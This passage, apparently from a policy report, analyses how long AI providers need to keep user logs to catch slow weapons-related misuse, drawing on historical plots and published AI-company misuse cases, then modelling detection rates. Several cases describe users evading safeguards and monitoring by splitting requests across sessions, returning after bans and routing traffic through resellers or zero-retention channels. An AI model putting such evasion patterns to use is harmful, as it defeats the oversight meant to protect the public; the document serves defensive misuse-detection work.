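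|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, March 20, 1995 | Tokyo subway attack | – | – | Matsumoto attack, June 1994 | Biological work in 1990 and from 1992 |
| Oklahoma City, April 19, 1995 | Bombing | – | – | First known gathering of materials, September 1994 | – |
| Norway, July 22, 2011 | Bombing and shootings | Move to a rented farm, May 2011 | – | Main purchases, autumn 2010; customs tip, December 2010 | Cover company, May 2009 |
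| Cologne, June 12, 2018 | Purchases from mid-May; arrest | – | – | Travel attempts, autumn 2017; first police notice, December 2017 | – |

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that made both biological and chemical weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs its work from the accounts of senior insiders. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who took part in the early stages of that research, dates the first biological programme to 1990, after the group did badly in a parliamentary election. That autumn, police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase. Aum feared a raid and dismantled its facilities, then started again in 1992. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that its nerve agent killed seven people in Matsumoto in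 June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

The whole effort took about five years, or somewhat under three counting from the restart. On the day of the Tokyo attack, even a log going back one year would have contained nothing from the biological programme's first years. Most detectors would also have failed because of the long pause. A detector with a one-year window could not have covered both the work of early 1990 and anything after the restart, so it would have treated the second programme as new.

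The police could have found out earlier. In 1993, neighbours of an Aum building complained about a foul smell, and police officers collected samples of what the group had sprayed, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Scientists later analysed the samples and suggested where the bacterium had come from. This was in effect a lookback, and it was possible only because the police had kept the samples for well over a year.

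The Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, took much less time to prepare. MacDonald, in a secondary account of terrorist planning, notes that the bombers were gathering materials by September 1994, and the federal indictment also dated the conspiracy from that month. MacDonald calls the interval before the April 19, 1995 attack eight months, but it was closer to seven. Logs kept for 180 days would have gone back to October 21, 1994, missing the first few weeks of gathering, and logs kept for 90 days would have missed the whole autumn. A state trooper stopped Timothy McVeigh, the main bomber, about an hour and a half after the explosion, so investigators could have asked for logs almost at once.

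Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, prepared alone for more than two years. He registered a farming company in May 2009, which later gave him a pretext for buying materials. He made most of his important purchases in the autumn of 2010 and moved to a rented farm in May 2011. Logs kept for ninety days would have covered his time on the farm, but covering the main purchases would have required about ten months of logs. Norway's security service received a customs tip about one purchase in December 2010 and did not follow it up in time. Breivik claimed to have been planning since 2002, but his own word is the only evidence for that date. Schuurman and colleagues consider him exceptional among lone attackers for his patience and secrecy, so his case is a better guide to the worst plausible lone offender than to a typical one.

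In Cologne, a thirty-day log would have covered the purchases from mid-May on, if somebody had preserved it promptly. Flade reports that a British intelligence agency noticed the purchases and warned Germany, which put the man under surveillance. The police had first heard of him on December 12, 2017, 182 days before the arrest, after he reported a lost passport. A 180-day log would have missed that date by two days. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in March 2020, according to DW's *10 years for IS ricin attack plan* (2020).

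The Cologne plot is the only one of the four that the authorities stopped in time, and it has by far the shortest buying stage. We can't tell from one case whether they caught it early because the man was careless, or whether the buying stage looks short because they cut it off.

### Biases in the record

People who lose interest, fail quietly or keep a weapon without using it rarely appear in court records. The American Terrorism Study includes only people whom federal prosecutors charged. It held 563 incidents when Smith and colleagues analyzed it, but fewer than half had usable dates. Many of the missing efforts may have been short, since people often give up soon after they start. Others may have been long and careful. Schuurman and colleagues found that only 26 percent of the lone attackers they studied took steps to keep their plans secret, and warned that those who do may be the most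 dangerous and the hardest to find. If careful people also work slowly, the record is missing some of the cases that matter most for log retention.

Police also have more time to notice long efforts. In the American data, 24 percent of plots that took 20 days or less failed, compared with about half of the longer ones. A study of completed attacks alone would therefore include too many quick plots, and a study of arrests alone would have the opposite bias. Smith and colleagues included both, which should reduce this problem.

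Researchers reconstruct the start of a plot afterward from devices, receipts and confessions, and they may miss the earliest steps, which makes the recorded duration too short. Smith and colleagues left out any act they could not firmly connect to a particular attack, which shortens their durations further. Schuurman and colleagues used the earliest likely date, which lengthens theirs. The planning time was unknown in nearly half of the 63 shootings that Silver and colleagues examined, although every case showed some evidence of planning.

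Undercover police work also distorts the recorded length of some plots. Some of the lone offenders in the American data had held planning meetings with undercover officers. An officer who promises to supply a weapon can make a plot move faster than it otherwise would, or prolong it to collect more evidence.

The durations of group programmes and lone efforts should probably not be averaged together. Aum had money, buildings, trained staff and a leader who kept changing his mind, all of which affected how long its weapons work took. A single person has fewer resources but needs no one's agreement. Groups also leave more traces, though they may spread them over several accounts.

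### Whether AI makes efforts shorter

A chatbot could plausibly shorten the early part of an effort. In the American data, the median act of recruitment came 225 days before the attack, earlier than any other common type of preparation. Someone who once had to find a knowledgeable accomplice might now ask a model instead. Gaining expertise also tended to come early, and a model can answer questions in seconds that might once have taken a week of reading.

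The Cologne case suggests how quickly a person can progress once someone else supplies the knowledge. Investigators believed the man followed instructions he found online, and German authorities alleged that a contact in the Islamic State advised him. He produced a small amount of poison about four weeks after his first known purchase. A capable model without working safeguards could give similar advice to many more people, and would be easier to find than such a contact.

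The main counterargument is that much of the time goes on things a chatbot can't do, such as waiting for goods to arrive and getting equipment to work. Breivik had to train at a shooting club for months to qualify for a pistol licence, however much he already knew. Aum's biological programme failed even though it had millions of dollars to spend and a leader with doctoral training in virology. Bleek attributes this partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it. A written answer is a poor substitute for that skill, but a model could supply some of it by helping someone work out what went wrong after each failure.

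Suppose an effort takes 100 days of learning followed by 100 days of buying and practice. If a model cut the learning to 20 days, the effort would shrink from 200 days to 120. If the model eliminated the learning, the effort would still take 100 days, longer than a ninety-day log could cover.

A shorter effort isn't always easier to catch with a short log. In the 120-day version, the person might ask the model everything in the first 20 days and then stop. By the day of the attack, the last question would be 100 days old, and a 30-day log would contain none of the questions. If the person kept asking for help with practical problems, the log would contain several.

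AI could make some efforts longer. A person who would have given up after the first failure may keep going if a model always has another suggestion. Models might also draw in people with no relevant training, who would have more to learn. These efforts would be missing from the older record because without AI they would have ended early or never begun.

Plot lengths were already changing before chatbots. In the American data, 38 percent of plots inspired by al-Qaeda took at least 286 days, while none of the later plots inspired by the Islamic State took that long. The later plotters also used simpler weapons, which probably explains much of the difference. If plots are shorter in the late 2020s, this alone won't show that AI was responsible. Researchers would need to compare efforts to get similar weapons with and without a model's help, measuring both from the first inquiry. The misuse cases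 that AI companies report may eventually help, though logs kept for only a short time often won't go back to the start of an effort.

AI probably shortens efforts held up by a lack of knowledge much more than those that depend on materials, permits or practice. That would lower the bottom of the range more than the top. Nobody has measured the effect on real weapons efforts, so it would be premature to cut a year to a month on that basis.

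### A defensible range

For a lone offender or a small group, one month to one year is a reasonable range for the time from the first concrete step to an attack or arrest. The purchases for Oklahoma City and Norway fall within this range, and the Cologne purchases fall just below it. But about a quarter of the American plots took 20 days or less, and somewhat under a quarter took more than a year.

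Weapons that are hard to make belong in the upper part of that range, roughly three months to a year, though a substantial minority take longer. This estimate is based on the American category of sophisticated attacks, which is too broad to be strong evidence about chemical or biological weapons in particular. A crude poison can take much less time, as in Cologne. For large organised programmes, two to five years is more realistic, but that estimate rests on very few cases, mainly Aum and the attacks of September 11, 2001, which al-Qaeda began planning in 1998 or 1999, according to MacDonald.

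## What misuse cases found by AI companies show

When AI companies report how long a weapons-related misuse case lasted, they usually report weeks or less. They can measure only the part of a project that used their model and is still in their records, which may be why these cases seem much faster than the plots of earlier decades. A rocket programme, for example, may have run for years before anyone in it opened an account.

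Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the main published collection of such cases. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases and six involving conventional weapons such as missiles and drones. Anthropic knows of no private company that had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The report gives a clear duration for only two of the eleven cases. The table shows the six cases with the most useful detail.

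| Case | Length of use | What first exposed it | One request or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant | Weeks, continuing after a ban | A blocked request | One, then a wider inquiry |
| Avian influenza research | Several weeks | Not stated | Probably many |
| Orthopoxvirus grant | About an hour | Not stated | One session |
| Guidance software, Yemen | Not stated | Internal investigation | Probably many |
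| Drone swarm, Russia | At most three and a half months | Internal investigation | Not stated |
| Procurement, Russia | Not stated | Not stated | Many ordinary requests and some explicit ones |

A case labeled "internal investigation" might have started with one flagged request, a tip from another company or an analyst's search through old traffic. Each would need a different amount of stored text, so these cases are weak evidence about how long providers need to keep logs.

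### One blocked request

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to change how well chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, spreads and evades the immune system. Such research is dual-use, and the applicants, who seemed to be civilians, planned to do it at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

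Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts the same month. The operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research. Anthropic inferred from those write-ups that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

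This case gives some support to the view that each request can be judged as it arrives, since a classifier that looked at one request stopped it and raised an alert. But a provider that stored nothing would have had much more trouble tracing the platform or recognising the same project when it returned. Some of the platform's traffic was under zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic seems to have learned about the developers mainly from accounts they used outside ZDR. After the bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR, so Anthropic probably has little record of what they asked.

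A month of logs was probably enough for the first stage of the inquiry, which began soon after the block. Anthropic needed records from the first investigation to connect the later write-ups with the May application. Its two-year limit for flagged text would cover those records, but a strict thirty-day limit might not.

### How long the other biological cases lasted

Anthropic discovered the influenza researcher in May 2026 but does not explain how. The researcher, who worked outside the United States, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Claude helped with study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic thinks the benefit to the researcher was limited, because its classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models. The plan was at a very early stage, though the data suggested that the research group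 probably had physical samples of the virus.

Such intensive use leaves plenty of evidence even in a short log. Suppose the researcher sent 3,000 messages, spread evenly over six weeks. A thirty-day log would hold about 2,140 of them, and a three-day log about 210. The hypothetical person who sends one relevant request a week would be much harder to find.

The orthopoxvirus case was much shorter. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. Someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on how these viruses evade the immune system, and finished in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it, partly because the research focused on weakening the virus.

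Keeping the log longer would have added nothing to the record of that hour. But research of this kind usually takes years, and the applicant may have asked about it before or afterward through a different account. This account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A detector that grouped requests by account would have mixed the applicant's questions with those of the other customers, and keeping the log for a year would only have added more requests to the same group.

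In the last two biological cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported countries, not for the biology.

One of the two, a researcher, wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help. If the researcher wrote them on schedule, this use lasted at least three months, longer than any duration Anthropic states for a biological case. A log kept for thirty days would then never have contained two reports at once. Anthropic evidently saw more than one, so either it had older text or the researcher wrote several reports close together.

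### Weapons software and procurement

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group divided the work so that no single session showed its full purpose. The group eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

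This is probably the clearest case of slow misuse in the set, because the group ran three weapons programmes and got as far as testing hardware. Without a start date, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a thirty-day log would have covered most of the work or only the end. The blocked requests are also evidence that checks on individual requests can expose a long project. A provider that kept only a count of the group's blocked requests would still have had repeated warnings.

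A small team of freelancers in Russia created accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, and in mid-May began using Claude to develop an autonomous drone swarm. Anthropic had stopped the project by the end of August. A provider that kept logs for only thirty days would have deleted the records of the accounts' first months by the time the drone work began. Investigators would probably have lost little useful evidence, though, because eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group did only ordinary freelance work.

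The drone case is better evidence for keeping a summary of an account's past than for keeping its text. The older traffic might have shown what the team normally did, which would make a sudden turn to weapons stand out. But a provider can easily record an account's age without keeping any prompts, and innocent users with old accounts often take up new interests too.

In another case, a defence researcher in China built 12 versions of targeting software for use against air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to targets in Taiwan. A change like this can give earlier requests a new meaning, but a provider can review them only if it has kept them. The researcher also ran a separate model on an internal network. Prompts sent only to that model would not appear in Anthropic's logs, however long Anthropic kept those logs.

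In the procurement case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tenders for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. The case may therefore be the best argument for linking many requests.

However, the same buyer had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who saw one of those briefings would have understood the project without the supplier searches. Anthropic doesn't say when the buyer requested them. If they came early, a classifier for sanctions evasion could have exposed the scheme almost at once. If they came late, the provider would have needed older logs to learn what the buyer had already arranged.

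### Documents that describe a whole project

Briefings, grant applications and progress reports appear in several of these cases. People who work for an organisation often have to explain their projects to a superior or funder, and they ask a model to help with the writing. Such a document can reveal months of work to a provider that keeps only a few days of logs.

OpenAI found something similar in a case that did not involve weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. These routine editing requests revealed much more of the activity than the refused request did. OpenAI concluded from its evidence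 that the effort was large and sustained.

Long logs therefore matter less for catching organisations than the length of their projects suggests. A lone offender is different because they don't need to brief a director or apply for a grant. None of Anthropic's eleven cases involves a lone person planning an attack, so they provide little evidence about the kind of effort for which long logs might matter most.

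OpenAI's cyber cases show a different kind of linking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used a few accounts to work on the same code across several conversations, which suggested continuing development rather than a single experiment.

In another case, Korean-language users ran many accounts during short periods, and each account seemed to be used for a different task. A year of logs from one account might have shown only that task, so investigators had to compare accounts over the same short period. If people seeking a weapon divided their work this way, a provider would gain more from better ways to connect accounts than from keeping logs longer.

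In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, attackers used a stolen API key against other organisations for roughly three weeks, one of the few published durations for a stolen key. A thirty-day log would have covered that period if someone had discovered the theft within about nine days of the last attack. This fits Anthropic's argument for a month of logs fairly well, but stolen keys are a poor guide to weapons efforts because the attackers know the key may stop working at any time.

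### A thirty-day search by institution

Anthropic also started from users instead of suspicious requests in the thirty-day sweep of state institutions mentioned earlier. It found roughly 35 research efforts, some with notable dual-use potential.

A search like this can find projects that never trigger a classifier, such as the work on venoms and toxins. But it requires knowing where a user works, which is often difficult because many of the people in Anthropic's cases hid their location or identity. A person working alone may have no relevant institution, and a provider can't search all users this way without reading a lot of innocent traffic.

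The sweep gives a rough idea of how many harmless projects reviewers would have to read. Even after Anthropic had narrowed the search to institutions that worried it, most of the 35 efforts, so at least 18, were ordinary. If 7 had been concerning, for example, reviewers would have had to understand four harmless projects for each concerning one. A search of all users would turn up far more harmless projects per concerning one. Anthropic does not give the exact split or say how many concerning projects the sweep missed, so these numbers are not a measured false-alarm rate.

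OpenAI uses context differently in its consumer products. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained reviewers look at the surrounding messages and relevant behaviour over time to interpret the flag. This is close to the compromise in which a provider preserves an account's history after one warning, except that saved ChatGPT conversations may already go back years.

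OpenAI does not report how many more dangerous users this finds, or how many harmless ones it flags. Those figures would be very useful for choosing a retention period. It would also be direct evidence for longer logs if reviewers often changed their decisions after reading messages more than a week old, whereas older text would add little if they rarely did.

According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026. OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT so that it can respond more cautiously to innocent-looking questions when a user's recent chats show signs of possible violence. How useful this is against slow misuse will depend on how far back those chats go.

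### From a ban to an attack

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to CP24 (2026) and a letter from OpenAI's vice-president for global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Neither source gives the day of the ban, so the attack came between 225 and 254 days after it.

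OpenAI's automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then examined it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the worrying chats took place over several days. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI decided against it because it did not see credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules.

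After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the attacker began using it soon after OpenAI banned the first account and continued until the day of the shooting. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who returned, but it did not detect the attacker's return for about eight months.

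The attacker used guns, so the case is little help in estimating how long it takes to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. But it is a rare case in which the public knows both when an AI company detected a person and when that person attacked. On the day of the attack, ordinary thirty-day logs would have gone back only to January 11. Logs kept for 180 days would have gone back to August 14, missing the second account's first weeks and everything from the first account. Logs kept for a year would have covered both.

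Those limits would have applied to unflagged API text, but the attacker used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had flagged the attacker's first account. OpenAI gave the police information about that account and shared the second. According to CP24, the police now have the attacker's transcripts.

Longer logs would probably not have prevented the shooting. In June, OpenAI already had enough material for some of its staff to want to call the police. It would have needed to recognise the banned user's return, not read older messages. A small record that reliably identified that person could have helped more than another year of prompts, by letting reviewers compare the new account's messages with the ones that led to the ban.

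The chikungunya platform also came back soon after its ban, so providers should not assume that a ban ends an effort when they decide how long to keep the evidence. If OpenAI had deleted everything about the first account thirty days after banning it, a reviewer who found the second account in autumn would have had nothing to compare it with.

Reporting a user to the police can make a short retention period less of a problem, because investigators can ask for the data while the provider still has it. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. However, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that OpenAI suspended the accounts of hundreds of users who had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025 but reported none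 of them to the authorities.

Many of these users may have been curious, joking or testing the model, and the police could do little with hundreds of vague reports. But if one of these users is arrested eight months later, the police will be asking OpenAI about that person for the first time. Whether OpenAI can answer will depend more on how long it keeps records of suspended accounts than on how long it keeps records of ordinary traffic.

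### Efforts the companies could not see

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. A project with a rocket test is more likely to appear in a public report than one abandoned after a few questions. The sample also depends on what the company counts as misuse. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says it is uncomfortable that AI companies have to make such judgments for society without democratic oversight.

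The biological cases are particularly hard to interpret. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate and chose to be cautious. Some or all of these projects may have been unrelated to weapons, so their durations should not be counted with those of past plots. They are more useful as evidence of how people use a model for long technical projects and which parts a provider notices.

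Deleted logs may also make the cases look shorter than they were. If logs are kept for thirty days, an unflagged five-month project would appear to be about a month old. The influenza researcher's "several weeks" could be how long the project actually used Claude, or it could partly reflect how far back Anthropic could read.

Anthropic could clear this up by publishing two dates for each case, that of the first relevant request it found and that of the oldest text from the user it could still read. If the first request came well after the oldest text, the log probably captured the start of the misuse. If the two dates were usually the same, Anthropic would have good reason to think many of its cases had started before the surviving logs did.

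## How much detection each retention length buys

Until AI companies publish such dates, anyone who sets a retention period has to estimate what a longer log would catch. A simple model can help show where extra months of logs matter and which assumptions most affect the estimate. It can't predict how many weapons efforts a provider would find, because nobody knows how many there are or how the people behind them use AI. Every duration, rate and threshold in the model is an illustrative assumption, so the resulting percentages are illustrative too.

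### Covering a whole effort

A log covers a whole effort if it still contains the first request on the effort's last day. This requires the effort to last no longer than the retention period of W days. The share of efforts that a log covers completely is therefore the share that last W days or less, written F(W).

In the model, the lengths of these efforts follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits durations because they can't be negative and a few are very long. In the base case, the median effort lasts 90 days and the log standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 1. Half of all efforts last between 46 and 177 days, and about one in fifty lasts more than two years.

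In symbols, F(W) = Φ(ln(W/90)), where W is the length of the log in days, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For a 180-day log, ln(180/90) is 0.69, so F(180) is 76 percent. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Illustrative assumption | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days | 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 30 days | 50% | 86% | 96% | 99% | Over 99% |
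| Median 90 days (base case) | 14% | 50% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| Median 180 days | 4% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Median 365 days | 1% | 8% | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Median 90 days, spread of 1.5 | 23% | 50% | 68% | 82% | 92% |

The returns diminish quickly in the base case. Extending retention from 30 days to 90 raises detection by 36 percentage points, or about 0.6 points for each extra day of storage. Extending it from one year to two adds only 6 points, or less than 0.02 points a day.

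The median length of an effort affects coverage more than anything else in the table. A ninety-day log covers about six efforts in seven if the median is a month, but one in twelve if it is a year.

The base case probably assumes too little variation in how long efforts take. Among the American plots described earlier, a quarter took 20 days or less and another quarter took at least 286 days, which is closer to a spread of 1.5 than to the base case's 1. With a spread of 1.5, a thirty-day log detects more than in the base case and a one-year log detects less, because more efforts are very short or very long.

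Complete coverage is also a strict test, since an investigator with the last two months of a three-month effort may have all they need. If traces are spread evenly over each effort, a thirty-day log in the base case contains an average of 43 percent of an effort's traces on the day the effort ends. That average rises to 76 percent for ninety days, 90 percent for 180 days and 97 percent for a year. Thirty-day logs would therefore cover only one effort in seven completely, but would still contain a fair part of the typical one.

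### Searching after an effort ends

Those figures assume that somebody searches the log on the last day. Lookback usually starts later, after a tip or an arrest. If an effort lasts D days and the search starts L days after it ends, the share of the effort that the provider can still recover is

max(0, min(D, W − L)) / D.

The log reaches back W days from the search, but the most recent L of those days came after the effort ended, so only W − L days are useful. The rest of the formula keeps the result between zero and 100 percent. The formula assumes that traces are spread evenly and that the provider stops deleting logs as soon as the search begins.

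For an illustrative effort of 180 days, the recoverable share is as follows.

| Retention period | No delay | 20 days' delay | 60 days' delay | 120 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 days | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0% |
| 180 days | 100% | 89% | 67% | 33% |
| 365 days | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Delays affect short logs most. A twenty-day delay removes two thirds of the traces from a thirty-day log but only a ninth from a 180-day log. With the base case's mix of long and short efforts, the same delay cuts the average share of traces in a thirty-day log from 43 to 18 percent.

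Delays of several weeks seem to be common in ordinary police work. *Kommt die IP-Adressen-Vorratsdatenspeicherung endlich?* (2026), by the German detectives' union BDK, says that crimes often come to light late and that a concrete lead often takes several weeks to firm up. The BDK wants internet companies to keep records for longer, so it has a reason to stress the delays. If the delay is typically four weeks, a thirty-day log would contain only the last two days of the misuse.

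People rarely spread their questions so evenly. A short log is less effective than the table suggests if they ask most of their questions early, and more effective if they ask most of them while struggling with the final steps.

### Linking requests during an effort

To catch an effort while it is still under way, a detector needs enough traces in one observation window to make the account stand out, not the whole record. But innocent people also send requests that look like traces. A toxicologist does, and a novelist or a student who has just watched a documentary might. The model counts these requests the same as real traces because the detector can't distinguish them.

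Suppose traces arrive at random but at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). A misuser leaves one every 15 days on average, and an innocent user leaves one every 60 days. If the average number in a window is m, the chance of exactly k traces is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The detector raises an alarm when an account reaches a set number of traces.

In thirty days, a misuser leaves an average of two traces and an innocent user leaves half a trace. With an alarm threshold of four, the detector catches 14 percent of misusers and flags 0.18 percent of innocent users. A threshold of three would catch 32 percent of misusers but flag eight times as many innocent users. The next table uses a threshold for each window that keeps false alarms between about 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

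| Window (illustrative) | Average traces, misuser | Average traces, innocent user | Alarm threshold | Innocent users flagged | Misusers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.18% | 14% |
| 90 days | 6 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.09% | 39% |
| 180 days | 12 | 3 | 10 | 0.11% | 76% |
| 365 days | 24 | 6 | 15 | 0.16% | 98% |

Longer retention improves detection because the difference between the average number of traces left by misusers and by ordinary users grows in proportion to the window, while random variation grows only with its square root. A misuser who averages two traces a month can easily leave just one in a given month and look like an ordinary user. Over six months, this is much less likely to happen by chance.

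This benefit depends on how far back the detector reads. Anthropic has not disclosed this, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to its system.

Experimental evidence also supports combining a user's activity across sessions. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found that a detector that judged sessions one at a time caught 44.6 percent of misuse spread over several sessions, while one that pooled sessions by user caught 75.0 percent. They assumed each misuser kept to one account and did not compare retention periods.

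### False alarms over long windows

A provider that keeps logs for longer also has to raise its alarm threshold. Innocent users leave an average of three traces in 180 days, so many will leave four or more. If the threshold stayed at four traces, the provider would flag about 7 percent of innocent users at 90 days, 35 percent at 180 days and 86 percent at a year.

In an illustrative service with 100,000 innocent users and ten misusers, a threshold of ten at 180 days flags about 110 innocent users and seven or eight misusers, which is a list reviewers could work through. Lowering the threshold to four catches all ten misusers but also flags about 35,000 innocent users.

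Raising the threshold doesn't help with innocent users who often ask about dangerous subjects. A researcher who leaves a trace every 20 days has about a 7 percent chance of triggering an alarm with the 30-day window and its threshold of four, and a 41 percent chance with the 180-day window and a threshold of ten. The chance rises because a longer window gives a more accurate measure of how often someone asks about a subject, and this researcher asks nearly as often as the misuser.

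*Let Them Steal* (2026), which concerns people who copy a model by sending it many queries, raises a similar worry that testing a detector on single queries may understate the risk of falsely flagging innocent heavy users, because their suspicion scores build up over a session. Its detector, which triggers only when several different signals persist together, had a false-alarm rate of 0.0 percent on a benchmark of 8,242 innocent queries. A weapons detector could similarly require different kinds of evidence, such as technical questions and suspicious purchasing, instead of a simple count, but it is unknown whether that would distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner.

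The figures so far are for a single check of each account, but a real detector runs every day or every month, and each run can flag more misusers and more innocent users. With a threshold of four, monthly checks of a thirty-day log would catch 60 percent of misusers over six months and flag 1 percent of innocent users. Rechecking the past thirty days after every request would raise those figures to roughly 81 and 3 percent.

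This makes thirty-day logs look better than in the single-look table. A fair comparison keeps false alarms over the whole six months about equal.

| Method over six months (illustrative) | Alarm threshold | Innocent users flagged | Misusers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six monthly checks of a 30-day log | 5 | 0.1% | 28% |
| One check of a 180-day log | 10 | 0.1% | 76% |
| Six monthly checks of a 30-day log | 4 | 1.0% | 60% |
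| One check of a 180-day log | 8 | 1.2% | 91% |

The longer window detects more misuse in both cases, by 48 points when the provider can tolerate few false alarms and by 31 points when it can tolerate ten times as many. A provider with many reviewers therefore gains less from keeping long logs than one with few.

Long windows also tend to give late warnings. A misuser takes 150 days on average to leave ten traces, so in a 180-day effort the alarm would often come about a month before the end. That may be early enough to prevent an attack, but the thirty-day checks could raise an alarm in the first or second month.

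### Efforts shorter than the window

The detection rates above apply only to efforts that last at least as long as the window. If an effort is shorter, part of the window is empty, but the threshold is still set for a full one. The next table shows the chance of an alarm on the last day of an effort, assuming the person left no traces before it began.

| Length of effort (illustrative) | 30-day window | 90-day window | 180-day window | 365-day window |
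|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 90 days | 14% | 39% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 180 days | 14% | 39% | 76% | 23% |
| 365 days | 14% | 39% | 76% | 98% |

With the base case's mix of lengths, the average chance of an alarm is about 13 percent for a 30-day window, 24 percent for 90 days, 28 percent for 180 days and 20 percent for a year. A provider using only a one-year window would catch fewer efforts than one using only a 90-day window.

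That is no reason to delete logs sooner, because a provider with a year of logs can run all four windows side by side and catch at least as many efforts as the best single window would. At worst, the false alarms would total about 0.5 percent of innocent users per look. But the average of 28 percent is a better guide to what six months of logs would catch than the 76 percent in the earlier table, which describes only people who take at least six months.

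### Traffic that no retention period can reach

So far we have assumed that the provider logs every relevant request and can link it to the right person. This is often false, because a customer has zero data retention (ZDR), someone runs a model privately, or a reseller or shared key hides who sent a request.

If a provider logs 80 percent of misusers' activity and can link 70 percent of what it logs to one person, it can use 56 percent of that activity for detection. The simplest way to allow for these gaps is to multiply each detection rate by 56 percent, which lowers the single-look rates for 30, 90 and 180 days from 14, 39 and 76 percent to 8, 22 and 42 percent. Even if the provider kept its logs forever, its detection rate could not exceed 56 percent. The 80 and 70 percent shares are illustrative, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish the real ones.

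Multiplying probably overstates detection because it treats each misuser as either fully visible or invisible, when many will be partly visible. If a provider can link only half of each person's traces, the average number of linked traces in 180 days falls from 12 to 6, and the chance of reaching the threshold of ten falls from 76 percent to 8 percent. Multiplying would give 38 percent. The cap may also be lower for misusers than for everyone else, since they have more reason to avoid being logged.

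Research on online manipulation has met the same limit. The method in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) works when the same linkable accounts keep taking part, but it may fail when an attack happens only once or the accounts can't be linked.

Because of the cap, what a provider should improve first depends on how long it already keeps logs. With a thirty-day log and the same 56 percent cap, moving to ninety days would raise complete coverage by about 20 points, while raising the linkable share from 70 to 80 percent would add only one. With a one-year log, the same improvement in linking would add about 7 points, compared with 3 to 4 from a second year of logs.

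### How old requested records are

No AI company appears to publish the age of the logs that police request. Phone and internet companies have received these requests for much longer, and two official studies show how old the requested records were.

The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) evaluates a former EU law that made companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Each country chose a retention period between six months and two years. Nine countries reported the age of the records their authorities requested in 2008, and 67 percent of those records were less than three months old.

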